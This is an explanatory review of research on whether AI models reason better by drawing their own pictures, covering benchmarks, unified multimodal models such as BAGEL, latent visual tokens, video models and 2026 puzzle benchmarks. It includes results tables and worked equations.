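*Blueprint-Bench 2*, from May 2026, gives an agent about twenty photographs of each of fifty apartments and a notepad that it keeps from one apartment to the next. A score of 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect floor plan. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score by late October 2026, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard.

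| Solver | Score |
|---|---|
| People (12 apartments only) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.000 |

The best score has risen by about 0.04 a month. The match with people is approximate because they drew only 12 of the 50 apartments.

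Half of the score comes from the number of room connections that appear in both the model's plan and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has six connections and the model draws six, four of them correct, the two plans contain eight different connections and the result is 4/8, or 0.5. The rest of the score covers the number of rooms and doors, the number of doors per room, how densely the rooms connect, and their orientation. The scoring doesn't compare the images themselves, as Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* summary confirms, so a plan with badly shaped rooms can still score well.

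Blueprint-Bench 2 is therefore better evidence that models can work out a layout from photographs than that they can draw precisely. Models get the number of rooms right about 90% of the time, and the weaker ones fail mainly on how the rooms connect. To work out the connections, a model has to recognise the same doorway from both sides, the kind of spatial task that models did very badly on a year earlier.

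*Paint What You See* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests precision more directly. A model must copy a reference image onto a canvas one brush stroke at a time. It specifies each stroke with 13 numbers, which set the path, thickness, opacity and colour. The model sees the updated canvas after each stroke, so it can correct its mistakes. The score combines how closely the painting matches the reference in structure, colour and edges.

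| Canvas | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Left blank | 0.446 |
| Filled with the image's average colour | 0.534 |
| Painted by GPT-5.5 | 0.426 |
| Painted by Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.472 |
| Painted by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 25 models | 0.535 |
| Painted by a program trained to paint, same number of strokes | 0.665 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as a single flat colour, although it captured some edges. GPT-5.5's final canvas was less similar to the reference than a blank one. Its best canvas had scored about 0.07 higher, but the model kept painting and made it worse. Gemini and the two Claude models made nearly all their progress in the first 5% of the strokes and then hardly changed the picture.

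The set-up probably made this harder than necessary. In the copying task, a model received only the reference and the current canvas, with no record of earlier strokes, so it couldn't tell whether its last stroke had helped. These models also predate the strongest ones of late 2026. Further training on 440,000 example strokes raised a small open model's score only from 0.432 to 0.459, so practice at painting alone didn't quickly solve the problem.

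Most models would not choose to draw one stroke at a time, though, and their code-drawn pictures have improved a lot. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reports that text-output models released in the second half of 2026 are much better at visual design than earlier ones. He asked Gemini 4 Neon for a poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. The model wrote it in SVG, a text format that describes shapes, and added the red rimu berries that the birds need for breeding.

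Google's AI Studio, where Willison ran the model, doesn't display SVG images, so the model couldn't see that some of the poster's text had overflowed its box. Willison sent it screenshots of the mistakes, and it corrected them. A coding agent that can run its own drawing code and open the result could check the image itself.

Willison's evidence is one person's experience and mostly concerns illustration, where a small error in position matters less than it does in a geometry problem. But code has an advantage for sketches too, because the model can move one line or relabel one point and leave everything else exactly as it was. Models that produce images directly can now edit a picture while preserving most of its details, but Willison notes that they still introduce odd glitches and that each image is flat, with no separate parts to adjust. Willison would still use them for photorealistic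 pictures, which are very hard to build shape by shape.

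## How are models built to reason with images of their own?

Researchers have built models that produce visual steps themselves instead of sketching through code or a drawing tool. Unified multimodal models alternate text with pictures they generate. Other models use latent visual tokens, which are internal vectors that represent a picture without being turned into one. Video models generate the whole solution as a clip. Each design assumes a different reason why reasoning in words fails, and the teams that built the systems reported most of the gains.

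### One network for text and pictures

Several of these systems start from BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built it from a language model by making a second copy of all its parameters. One copy handles text and the pictures in the input, and the other handles pictures the model draws. Both copies attend to the same sequence at every layer, so the model can use every earlier word when it draws a picture, and can use the picture when it writes later words.

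BAGEL represents each picture in two ways. One encoder, like those in ordinary multimodal language models, turns the picture into vectors that represent its content. A second encoder compresses the pixels into vectors called latents, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 latents, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels.

The model writes text one token at a time, but it draws all the latents of a picture together by gradually removing noise. During training, the software mixes the latents $z$ of a real picture with random noise $\epsilon$:

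$$z_s = (1-s)\,z + s\,\epsilon$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). Given $z_s$ and the context $C$, which is everything earlier in the sequence, the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the difference between the noise and the picture. Its loss is

$$\big\lVert v_\theta(z_s, s \mid C) - (\epsilon - z)\big\rVert^2$$

Suppose one number in a latent should be 2 and its noise value is −1. The correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. To draw, the model starts from the noise value and subtracts one fiftieth of the prediction in each of fifty steps, ending at −1 − (−3) = 2.

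In the small maze with the tempting corridor, a model of this kind might write that the walker should go up two squares, then generate a marker that starts a picture. The software adds noisy latents to the sequence, and the drawing copy refines them while attending to the original maze and the written plan. Once the picture is finished, its clean latents replace the noisy ones. The other encoder also processes the picture and adds its own vectors to the context. The model then goes back to writing text, and each later token can use both sets of vectors.

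Reading the picture with the second encoder seems to matter for harder tasks. When Deng and colleagues left out that encoder's vectors, BAGEL's results on ordinary image editing hardly changed, but its results on edits that require reasoning fell by 16%.

Other unified models use different designs. Anole represents a picture as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one by one, as it does with words. According to *G²TR* (2026), InternVL-U adds a specialised drawing component to an existing multimodal language model. Deng and colleagues argue against connecting a language model to a separate image generator through a small number of vectors, because much of the context could be lost.

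All these designs assume that models fail because they have no picture of the current state, and that a model can learn to draw that state correctly and read its own drawing.

### Teaching a model when and what to draw

BAGEL could not originally alternate text and pictures within one answer. *Zebra-CoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides 182,384 worked solutions with correct intermediate pictures to teach it to do so. The solutions cover science questions, 2D and 3D visual puzzles, and games.

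Some solutions came from existing material. For 1,061 mathematics problems whose diagrams existed as plotting code, the researchers rendered pictures of both the problem and the solution. Programs generated many of the other solutions. For chess, the program Stockfish found the best move in a position, and the researchers randomly chose three other legal moves and drew each move on its own board. This teaches a model to compare the results of several moves before choosing one, a simple form of lookahead. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 then filled in or improved the written reasoning around the pictures.

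The researchers trained BAGEL on these solutions and added a loss for the marker that opens a picture, so that the model also learned when to draw. They published examples of BAGEL's reasoning but no scores. After training, Anole improved from 6 to 24 correct answers out of 142 on their own test and by an average of 4.9 points on seven other benchmarks. The largest gain was on VisuLogic, from 8.5% to 21.8%. However, they compared the trained Anole only with the original model. Training on the same problems without pictures might have produced much of the gain.

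MathCanvas, another 2025 project, trained BAGEL to draw while solving mathematics problems. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of BAGEL on five sets of mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | DynaMath | WeMath | MathVerse | MathVista | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, reasoning in words | 38.6 | 37.1 | 43.0 | 68.8 | 23.0 | 42.1 |
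| BAGEL trained on Zebra-CoT | 39.0 | 34.5 | 48.2 | 81.0 | 16.7 | 43.9 |
| BAGEL trained by MathCanvas | 42.3 | 35.3 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 24.0 | 47.1 |

MathCanvas improved the average by five points, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the pictures from that of extra mathematics training. Gao and colleagues also ran the MathCanvas model on MathVista, WeMath and DynaMath with drawing blocked. It averaged 51.8% with drawing and 51.2% without, while the original BAGEL averaged 48.2%, so most of the improvement on these benchmarks remained without drawing.

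ThinkMorph, also from 2025, is another unified model that learned to alternate text and pictures. In *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same model with and without pictures, which also controls for training. The pictures raised its score on tracking a bouncing ball from 37.3% to 48.0% and on mazes from 5.1% to 8.9%, but lowered it on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 22.2% to 18.3%. Pictures may help more with following a movement than with choosing a good sequence of moves.

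### Rewards for each change between text and pictures

A unified model can alternate text and pictures without either influencing the other, which Li, Zhou and colleagues call modal isolation. In one maze, a model wrote a list of moves, then drew a path that did not match them and went through walls. It then wrote that the path hit no walls and reached the goal.

Their training method, MoTiF (June 2026), treats each drawing as two changes, from text to picture and from picture back to text. For drawing $i$, let $\hat w_i$ be the state that the text asks for, $w_i$ the state that the picture shows, and $\tilde w_i$ the state that the next piece of text reads from it. If $d$ measures how much two states differ, the total loss over $K$ drawings is

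$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\alpha\, d(\hat w_i, w_i) + \beta\, d(w_i, \tilde w_i)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Suppose the text asks for a box at B2, the picture shows it at B3, and the next text reads B2. The first term is positive because the drawing is wrong, and the second is positive because the model misread the drawing, even though the two mistakes cancel out and the reasoning continues correctly. Rewarding only correct final answers could miss both mistakes.

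In practice, nobody can compute $d$ exactly, so a judge model estimates it from the text and the pictures. The researchers trained in two stages a separate version of BAGEL for each of four puzzles.

The first stage targets the change from picture to text. The researchers replaced one picture in each correct worked solution with a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote new text that pointed out the mistake and either asked for a new drawing or continued from what the picture should have shown. The researchers kept only the examples that passed the judge and trained BAGEL on them, leaving the wrong pictures out of the drawing loss so that the model would not learn to copy them.

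The second stage used reinforcement learning to train the step from text to picture. BAGEL received the beginning of a correct solution, up to a drawing instruction, and produced sixteen pictures for that instruction. The judge gave each picture a reward of 1 if it matched the correct one in the ways that mattered and 0 otherwise. Training made the better pictures more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

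| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Changing a 3D scene | Ball tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 16.7% | 10.1% | 45.3% | 29.3% |
| After the first stage | 43.7% | 67.1% | 87.7% | 70.3% |
| After both stages | 50.0% | 70.6% | 90.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.7% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 77.3% |

The average rose by 45.6 points, but the untrained BAGEL is a weak comparison because the other versions were each trained on thousands of puzzles of the type in the test. The table has no version trained on the same puzzles in words, or with pictures but without the wrong-picture examples. The second stage gives a clearer result because it starts from the trained model and works only on drawing. It raised the average score by 3.8 points and the share of pictures that the judge accepted from 64.7% to 70.9%.

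Some training examples continue correctly past a wrong picture. To do the same, the model must already know from its own text what the picture should have shown, so it may not have needed the picture.

### Abandoning a drawing early

To measure how each drawing affected the answer, Gao and colleagues stopped a model when it began to draw, then let it continue once with the picture and once without it. On MathVision, another set of mathematics questions, the MathCanvas model's pictures turned a wrong answer into a right one in 27.1% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 25.5%. The two effects nearly cancel out, which explains why blocking every drawing changed the model's scores so little.

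A bad drawing can be worse than no drawing because it stays in the context. In one example, the model redrew a geometric figure as an irregular shape that did not close. After that, 92% of the text tokens attended more to this drawing than to the original figure, and the model used an edge that existed only in the drawing.

Drawing can help a model in one attempt at a problem and hurt it in another. This happened on 40.5% of the problems when the model tried each one sixteen times. The model therefore has to decide during each attempt whether to draw, because the problem alone doesn't determine whether drawing will help.

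Their method, AdaViG (July 2026), makes this decision after five of the fifty drawing steps. By then the picture is still mostly noise, but the attention weights already indicate what the model is basing it on. Let $m_{\text{text}}$ be the share of the unfinished picture's attention that goes to the earlier text, and $m_{\text{in}}$ the share that goes to the input picture. AdaViG computes a measure called generation intent:

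$$I = \frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{in}}}$$

A low value suggests that the text contains no clear plan for the drawing. The other measure, visual fidelity $F$, is the share of attention that goes to the vectors describing what the input picture shows. If $F$ is low, the drawing may not match the input picture. AdaViG abandons the drawing only if both values are low, because a high value on one measure can make up for a low value on the other.

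The MathCanvas model uses thresholds of 0.6 for $I$ and 0.01 for $F$. Suppose 10% of an unfinished picture's attention goes to the text, 15% to the input picture (including 0.5% to the vectors that count towards $F$), and the rest to itself. Then $I$ is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 and $F$ is 0.005, both below their thresholds, so the model drops the drawing and returns to text. If 30% went to the text, $I$ would be 0.67 and the drawing would continue.

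| How the MathCanvas model draws | Drawings dropped | MathVista | WeMath | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes every drawing | 0% | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.3% |
| Drops half of them at random | 50% | 77.4% | 35.6% | 42.9% |
| Never draws | 100% | 76.9% | 34.1% | 42.7% |
| Uses AdaViG | 43% | 81.3% | 38.8% | 48.0% |

Because the model is the same in every row, extra training can't explain the differences. The researchers chose the thresholds on MathVision, which isn't among the test sets. Dropping drawings at random made little difference, so the gain of about four points seems to come from choosing which ones to drop.

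AdaViG also raised the Zebra-CoT version of BAGEL from 43.9% to 47.0% on average over the five sets, and cut its time per WeMath problem from 41.6 seconds to 22.6. That version draws 4.8 pictures per problem, compared with 1.3 for the MathCanvas model, so it has more drawing time to save. AdaViG can't improve a bad drawing. It depends on the model drawing well enough for some pictures to help, and on the model's attention being a reliable way to identify the bad ones.

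### Replacing the picture with vectors

In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model doesn't need to generate every pixel of an image to reason with it, just as a person solving a maze in their head doesn't need to imagine the texture of the walls. They also argue that training one model to do so can weaken its reasoning. Their method, Mirage, is based on the assumptions that models fail because they have to put every step into words, and that a compact visual cue can replace the words.

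A language model normally converts its final internal vector at each position, the hidden state, into a word. When a Mirage model generates a special marker, it skips this conversion and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input. It does this four times, then goes back to writing words. Mirage is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can't generate pictures.

To create training data, the researchers made a helper picture for each problem, such as a maze with the correct route marked in red arrows. A larger model then wrote reasoning that refers to the picture. Each task had 1,000 examples. Training has three stages:

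1. The model's own image encoder turns the helper picture into vectors, one per patch, and the software averages them in groups to get four targets $\hat e_1,\dots,\hat e_4$. The model learns to make its hidden states $h_j$ point in the same direction as these targets while also predicting the text. With $\ell_{\cos}$ as a loss based on the angle between two vectors, the total is
$$\mathcal L_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{4}\ell_{\cos}(\hat e_j, h_j) + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$$
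2. The researchers drop the first term and keep only the text loss. The model now continues from its own four vectors instead of the correct ones, and training adjusts those vectors in whatever way makes the following text more accurate.
3. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

Both supervised stages improved accuracy on a route-planning task. The model scored 58% after both stages, 52% without the first and 21% without the second. The comparison below uses that task and an easier one, in which the model predicts the result of a given list of moves.

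| Training | Predicting the result | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6% |
| Answers only | 83% | 72% |
| Answers only, with latent tokens | 86% | 76% |
| Written reasoning | 84% | 47% |
| Written reasoning, with latent tokens | 87% | 58% |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 85% | 51% |
| The same, with latent tokens | 89% | 60% |

The versions with and without latent tokens learned from the same problems, so these comparisons control for practice on the task. The tokens helped in every comparison, by 3 to 11 points. But even with latent tokens, the models that learned to write out their reasoning planned routes worse than those that learned only the answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the automatically written reasoning contained mistakes, and that explicit reasoning may help little on tasks that rely heavily on perception.

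Four vectors may also be too few. If a picture has 256 patches, each target averages 64 of them, and a thin red arrow could almost disappear in the average. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) notes that such compression tends to dilute the details that matter. But using eight vectors in Mirage lowered accuracy on the prediction task from 87% to 75%, probably because errors build up when each vector depends on the previous ones.

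*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a component called a vision head to an existing multimodal language model. The head produces a full set of vectors for each imagined picture, one vector at a time, using the model's hidden state, the vectors of earlier pictures and the vectors it has already produced for the current one. The method assumes that the model's visual features are good enough to reason with and that the model only lacks a way to produce new ones.

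Training the head uses a single loss, the distance between the predicted vectors $l^*$ and the vectors $l$ that the image encoder gives for the correct picture:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = D(l^*, l)$$

The sum of absolute differences worked slightly better for $D$ than a measure of angle. The rest of the model stays frozen, so learning to sketch can't damage its reasoning. A separate sketch decoder, trained on 50 million simple drawings, can turn the vectors into pictures so that people can see what they represent, which Mirage doesn't offer. The decoder's loss adds up errors in the redrawn image, its compressed form and its patch vectors. The model doesn't need the decoder to reason.

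The researchers trained the models on 47,800 small mazes with step-by-step pictures and tested them on 500 others. Gemma3-12B solved 70.0% when it reasoned in text and 72.2% when it also used sketches. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 52.6% to 53.0%, a difference of two mazes. The text versions were trained on the same mazes, so the comparison is well controlled, but the benefit of sketching is very small. Gemma's sketches showed a valid route 75.6% of the time, though a correct drawing didn't guarantee a correct list of moves.

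Later methods, such as *Sketch-in-Latents* (2025), also alternate words with vectors that the model learns to match to visual content.

### Acting out the solution as a video

A video model can show the walker moving through the maze. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 could solve some mazes this way without being trained on them. It calls the sequence a chain of frames, comparing the frames to the written steps of a language model. This design assumes that words and single pictures can't show continuous movement, and that a model trained on video has learned to keep walls and objects in place from one frame to the next.

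Video models improve a lot with training on the task. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) introduced VR-Bench, a benchmark of 7,920 computer-generated maze videos of five types. Video models trained on such videos did better than leading multimodal language models, and generating several videos per maze made them 10–20% more reliable. To tell whether the advantage comes from the video format, one would need to compare them with language models that had the same training on mazes.

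The comparison with written steps may be misleading, because these models don't make the frames in order. They use the kind of noise removal that BAGEL uses for a picture, but apply it to the whole clip at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, looked at what a video model expects the final clip to be at each step. In the notation used for BAGEL, this estimate is

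$$\hat z = z_s - s\,v_\theta(z_s, s \mid C)$$

In one early estimate, a robot took both the upper and the lower route through a maze. One route faded over the following steps until only the other was left. The researchers found such overlapping alternatives in 72% of 200 examples and concluded that the reasoning takes place across the noise-removal steps rather than across the frames.

They then replaced parts of the unfinished clip with noise. Replacing every frame at a single step lowered the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step did much less damage. This fits their conclusion, but the fading routes are more direct evidence. The noise test is uneven, since replacing every frame wipes out the entire clip, while replacing one leaves neighbouring frames from which the model can restore it.

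If a whole route takes shape at once, a video model doesn't have to choose each move by how good it looks at the time. It can still settle on the wrong route, and *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) finds that it makes this choice early in the process. For mazes too long for one clip, the study starts a new clip from the last frame of a successful one. This lets the model handle longer mazes, but the earlier clips end before the exit, and a model judging where to stop could end up in a dead end, like the walker in the tempting corridor.

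## Do self-made images improve the answers?

Three benchmarks published in 2026 suggest that self-made images usually don't improve the answers. Models that made their own images mostly did no better than models that reasoned in words, and often did worse. The clearest exception is Google's Nano Banana 2, which doubled its score on easy grid puzzles by first drawing coordinates over them. Some of the researchers think the images help so little because they are often wrong, and others because the models often can't use a correct one. The benchmark results are stronger evidence than most of the gains reported so far, because the researchers were testing models that other teams had built.

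### Puzzles that resist transcription

Zeller and colleagues designed *MentisOculi*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, around problems that people solve by eye and that are hard to put into a few words. It has five tasks:

| Task | What the solver has to work out |
|---|---|
| Form Board | Which of five pieces fill an outline exactly |
| Hinge Folding | How far to turn each hinge in a chain of shapes to match a target |
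| Paper Fold | Where the holes are when a folded and punched sheet is opened |
| Rush Hour | Which cars to move, and in which direction, so that the red car can leave |
| Sliding Puzzle | How to slide the pieces of a cut-up photograph back into place |

A puzzle's level, from 1 to 5, is the fewest steps needed to solve it, and each task has 30 puzzles per level. In Rush Hour, the cars stand at odd angles rather than on a grid, and a moving car slides until it touches something.

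Accuracy fell as the level rose, and by Level 5 every model was at or below chance. Chance is set fairly high for the two tasks that need a sequence of moves, because it is the probability that six random moves reach the goal at any point along the way. Models fell below this baseline mainly because they stopped too early.

The researchers compared every way of making images on Rush Hour. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Gemini 3 Pro Image, the versions of Google's models that can put pictures into their reasoning, did no better than the corresponding models that reason in text alone. Two video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, never beat chance, even though the scoring program ignored small visual faults and anything a car did after its first move.

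To test latent visual tokens, the researchers trained models with the Mirage and Latent Sketchpad methods on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles, then trained the same base models on the same puzzles without the visual tokens. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Level | Mirage | Mirage, text only | Latent Sketchpad | Latent Sketchpad, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
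| 2 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Mirage with visual tokens beat the commercial models, which had not been trained on the puzzles, at Levels 2 and 3, but the text-only column shows that nearly all of that lead came from training on the puzzles. The differences between the two Mirage columns are small, since one puzzle is worth 3.3 points. The visual versions also had an extra stage of training, which should have favoured them.

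### Rush Hour without the picture

The poor scores could mean that Rush Hour is too hard for these models in any form. To test this, Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with a complete text description giving the size of the lot, the exit, and each car's centre, length, width, angle and direction of travel.

The description doesn't mention which cars are in the way. In one puzzle, the red car is 0.90 wide and has to drive straight down to the exit. Car B stands directly in front of it, 2.00 long, 0.90 wide and turned by 30 degrees. To clear the red car's path, B has to slide at least

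$$\frac{1.00\cos 30^\circ + 0.45\sin 30^\circ + 0.45}{\cos 30^\circ} \approx 1.78$$

The first two terms are how far B extends sideways from its centre, and the third is half the red car's width. The solver then has to check whether anything stops B before it has moved that far, and do the same for a second car further down.

Given this text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people looking at the pictures. The five people, all doctoral students and two of them authors of the study, were told to answer quickly and had at most 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved more than 60% of the Level 5 puzzles. Given the picture instead, Gemini 3 performed like people who had only five to ten seconds.

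Both models could therefore plan the moves and do the geometry in words, which people would find very tedious for this layout, but they couldn't read the numbers from the picture. This supports the idea that spatial problems can be solved in words, though only once someone has written the problem down exactly.

### Correct pictures that didn't help

Zeller and colleagues then replaced the models' own pictures with oracle images, which show the state after each step of a correct solution. On Form Board, these images raised the scores of both Gemini image models well above those of their text-only counterparts. This is the least surprising result, because the images show the right pieces going into the outline one at a time, and the solver only has to list them.

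On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, the oracle images only brought the image models level with the text-only ones. On Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, they gave little or no benefit. This is odd because the oracle images for Rush Hour show the parking lot after each move of a solution, so a model could copy the answer just by spotting which car moved and whether it went forward or backward. The prompt may partly explain this. It described the images as intermediate images that the model must use, but didn't say that they showed a solution in order. Giving the model the images one at a time didn't help either.

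GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which can't make images, gained considerably more from the same pictures than the unified models did. The benefit depends heavily on the model, as it did in MIRA, where supplied drawings helped some models far more than others.

### Two different answers at once

When a unified model attempts a Rush Hour puzzle, it lists moves in its text and shows moves in its pictures. If the model were reasoning with its pictures, the two sets of moves should agree. Zeller and colleagues used a program to extract the moves from the pictures and compared them with the moves in the text.

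Even on Level 1, the easiest, only the text or only the picture was right in about half of the puzzles that the models solved. The pictures solved some Level 1 puzzles that the text got wrong, but from Level 2 onward the text did much better. Gemini 3 Pro Image gave conflicting text and pictures more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, although its text was right nearly twice as often. This looks like the modal isolation that MoTiF is meant to remove through training, but in much stronger commercial models.

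The unified models also didn't always draw when asked to. Gemini 3 Pro Image produced no valid sequence of pictures for 27% of the puzzles, even with up to nine attempts at each. At two levels of Hinge Folding it failed on 80%, which leaves six puzzles to judge it by. Counting its text-only answers as well hardly changed the scores.

### Longer reasoning, tools and the bill

The researchers also tried four things that often help models reason in words. Worked examples helped only at Level 1, whether or not they included pictures. An automatic search through 57 versions of the prompt found nothing better than the original. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 wrote about 13 times as much as at the lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. A Python tool made no meaningful improvement either, because the model mostly used it to crop and resize the picture, not to search for a solution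 as the programs in Vis2State do.

Images are also expensive. One video from Veo 3.1 cost $3.20, more than 21 times as much as an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and more than 60,000 times as much as a text answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. At those prices, the 150 Rush Hour puzzles would cost $480 with video, about $23 with generated pictures and less than a cent with text, for roughly similar accuracy. Prices change quickly, so the exact ratios will be out of date, but video would have to be much better than text to justify the extra cost.

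### One prepared aid or a picture after every move

*MentisOculi* mostly tested pictures that show successive states of the puzzle. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, compared these with a single picture that only makes the original easier to read. Their benchmark, VGAU-Diag, appeared in August 2026. It has six kinds of puzzle, all on grids:

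- mazes
- Sokoban
- Path, in which the solver names the letters along a route
- Onet, in which the solver clears matching pairs of fruit
- Parking, a version of Rush Hour
- Klotski, a sliding-block puzzle

Each kind has 100 puzzles, divided into three levels of difficulty. In the mazes, easy routes take up to 6 moves, medium routes 7 to 17, and hard routes 18 to 30. Models have to write out a complete solution, and for most puzzles it must be the shortest possible to count toward the main score.

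The single aid is a copy of the puzzle with grid lines and a coordinate in every cell. In the step-by-step condition, the model names one move, receives a picture of the board after that move, and continues. Software drew the pictures in both conditions, so they were always correct. The percentages below are averages of the separate scores for the six kinds of puzzle.

| Model | Difficulty | Words only | Grid supplied | Picture after every move |
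|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Easy | 84.2 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| | Medium | 58.9 | 72.2 | 26.1 |
| | Hard | 24.3 | 39.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Easy | 56.7 | 94.2 | 58.3 |
| | Medium | 19.4 | 72.8 | 13.3 |
| | Hard | 8.7 | 40.3 | 3.0 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Easy | 22.5 | 72.5 | 21.7 |
| | Medium | 3.9 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| | Hard | 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.0 |

The grid helped all three models at every level. Qwen3.6-Plus solved none of the hard mazes without the grid and 98% with it. The grid adds no information about the route, so without it the model must have had trouble identifying which cells were walls.

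The step-by-step pictures did not help on easy puzzles and did harm on the rest. Unlike the oracle images in *MentisOculi*, they show the result of whatever move the model chose and don't reveal the solution. The model also had to commit to one move at a time. Schepanowski and Ling had also asked for single moves, and their models did worse that way than when writing out a whole plan. A single wrong move also makes the run fail, because the model has no spare moves to correct it.

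With coordinates on every step-by-step picture, GPT-5.4 solved 56.7% of the medium puzzles. This was more than twice its score with plain step-by-step pictures, but no better than reasoning in words and well below the 72.2% it reached with a single grid. The single grid had the same coordinates, so the remaining gap probably comes from choosing moves one by one.

### When the model draws the aid itself

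Nano Banana 2 was the strongest of the ten unified models in the study. The table gives its scores on the easy puzzles. There are about twenty easy puzzles of each kind, so one puzzle is worth about five points.

| Puzzle | Words only | Own grid | Supplied grid | Own picture after every move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 35 | 55 | 85 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 20 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| Path | 25 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
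| Onet | 35 | 70 | 100 | 15 |
| Parking | 10 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Klotski | 10 | 30 | 60 | 5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 15.0 |

Drawing a grid helped on all six kinds of puzzle, which is the best evidence in these studies that a model can improve its answers by making a picture. But the grid doesn't show a new state or the result of a possible move. It mainly helps the model copy positions into text, which the model then reasons about in words. When Nano Banana 2 instead drew the solution, for example as a red line through the maze, it averaged 17.5%.

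The eight open unified models, including BAGEL, solved almost no puzzles using words alone and few more with pictures of any kind. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested these models' self-made images only on the easy puzzles.

### The step count that gave the answer away

Some of the open models seemed to benefit from drawing every step. Show-o2 solved none of the easy Parking puzzles when it reasoned in words, but 56.6% when it drew each step. But scores stayed high when Zhu and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 61.6% of the easy mazes with noise after every move, compared with 45.0% with pictures made by Nano Banana 2.

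This happened because the harness looked up the length of the shortest solution and ran exactly that many rounds, so every attempt ended at the right moment. Suppose a Parking puzzle is solved by moving the red car right three times. If the harness stops after three rounds, a model that outputs "red car, right" every time will solve the puzzle whether or not it uses any of the images.

Under a revised procedure, the model estimated after each round how many steps were left, and the run ended when the estimate was zero. Scores on Parking fell from 56.6% to 0% for Show-o2 and from 40.0% to 0% for LLaDA2.0-Uni. Nearly all the other gains from step-by-step drawing also disappeared. The new procedure may be a little harsh, since a model now fails if it solves the puzzle but miscounts the steps left. But a model that was using its pictures should be able to detect that the red car had reached the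 exit.

Zhu and colleagues took the original procedure from earlier benchmarks, so the same leak may have inflated results elsewhere.

### A wrong picture can be worse than noise

To separate drawing from reading, Zhu and colleagues gave each reader aids of different quality for the easy mazes. The readers were six Qwen models, which don't draw. The table shows the percentage of mazes that two of them solved with a single aid.

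| Source of the aid | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| Random noise | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| Picture of a different puzzle | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Drawn by Qwen-Image-Edit | 26.6 | 58.3 |
| Drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| Drawn correctly by software | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Noise lowered both readers' scores. A clear picture of the wrong maze lowered them far more, especially for the stronger reader, because it looked usable and the model relied on it. Only good pictures raised the score, and their quality mattered a great deal for a competent reader. Qwen3.6-Plus gained 13 points from the best generated pictures and 30 from perfect ones.

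### Drawing first on a wider range of questions

*MentisOculi* and VGAU-Diag consist only of puzzles, while *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, March 2026) has 3,000 questions in 30 subtasks, including geometry, physics, charts, spatial relations, optical illusions and games. Each unified model was told to answer directly in one test and to draw something helpful before answering in another. The paper also compares the unified models with the ordinary multimodal language models they were built on.

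The unified models usually did worse than the models they were built from, even when they answered directly. OmniGen2 lost 2.5 points against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and MammothModa2 lost 7.8 against Qwen3-VL-8B. BAGEL gained 2.5, but it has no exact counterpart, so the comparison is with the nearest available model. Learning to generate images seems to weaken a model's ability to understand them, at least with current training methods.

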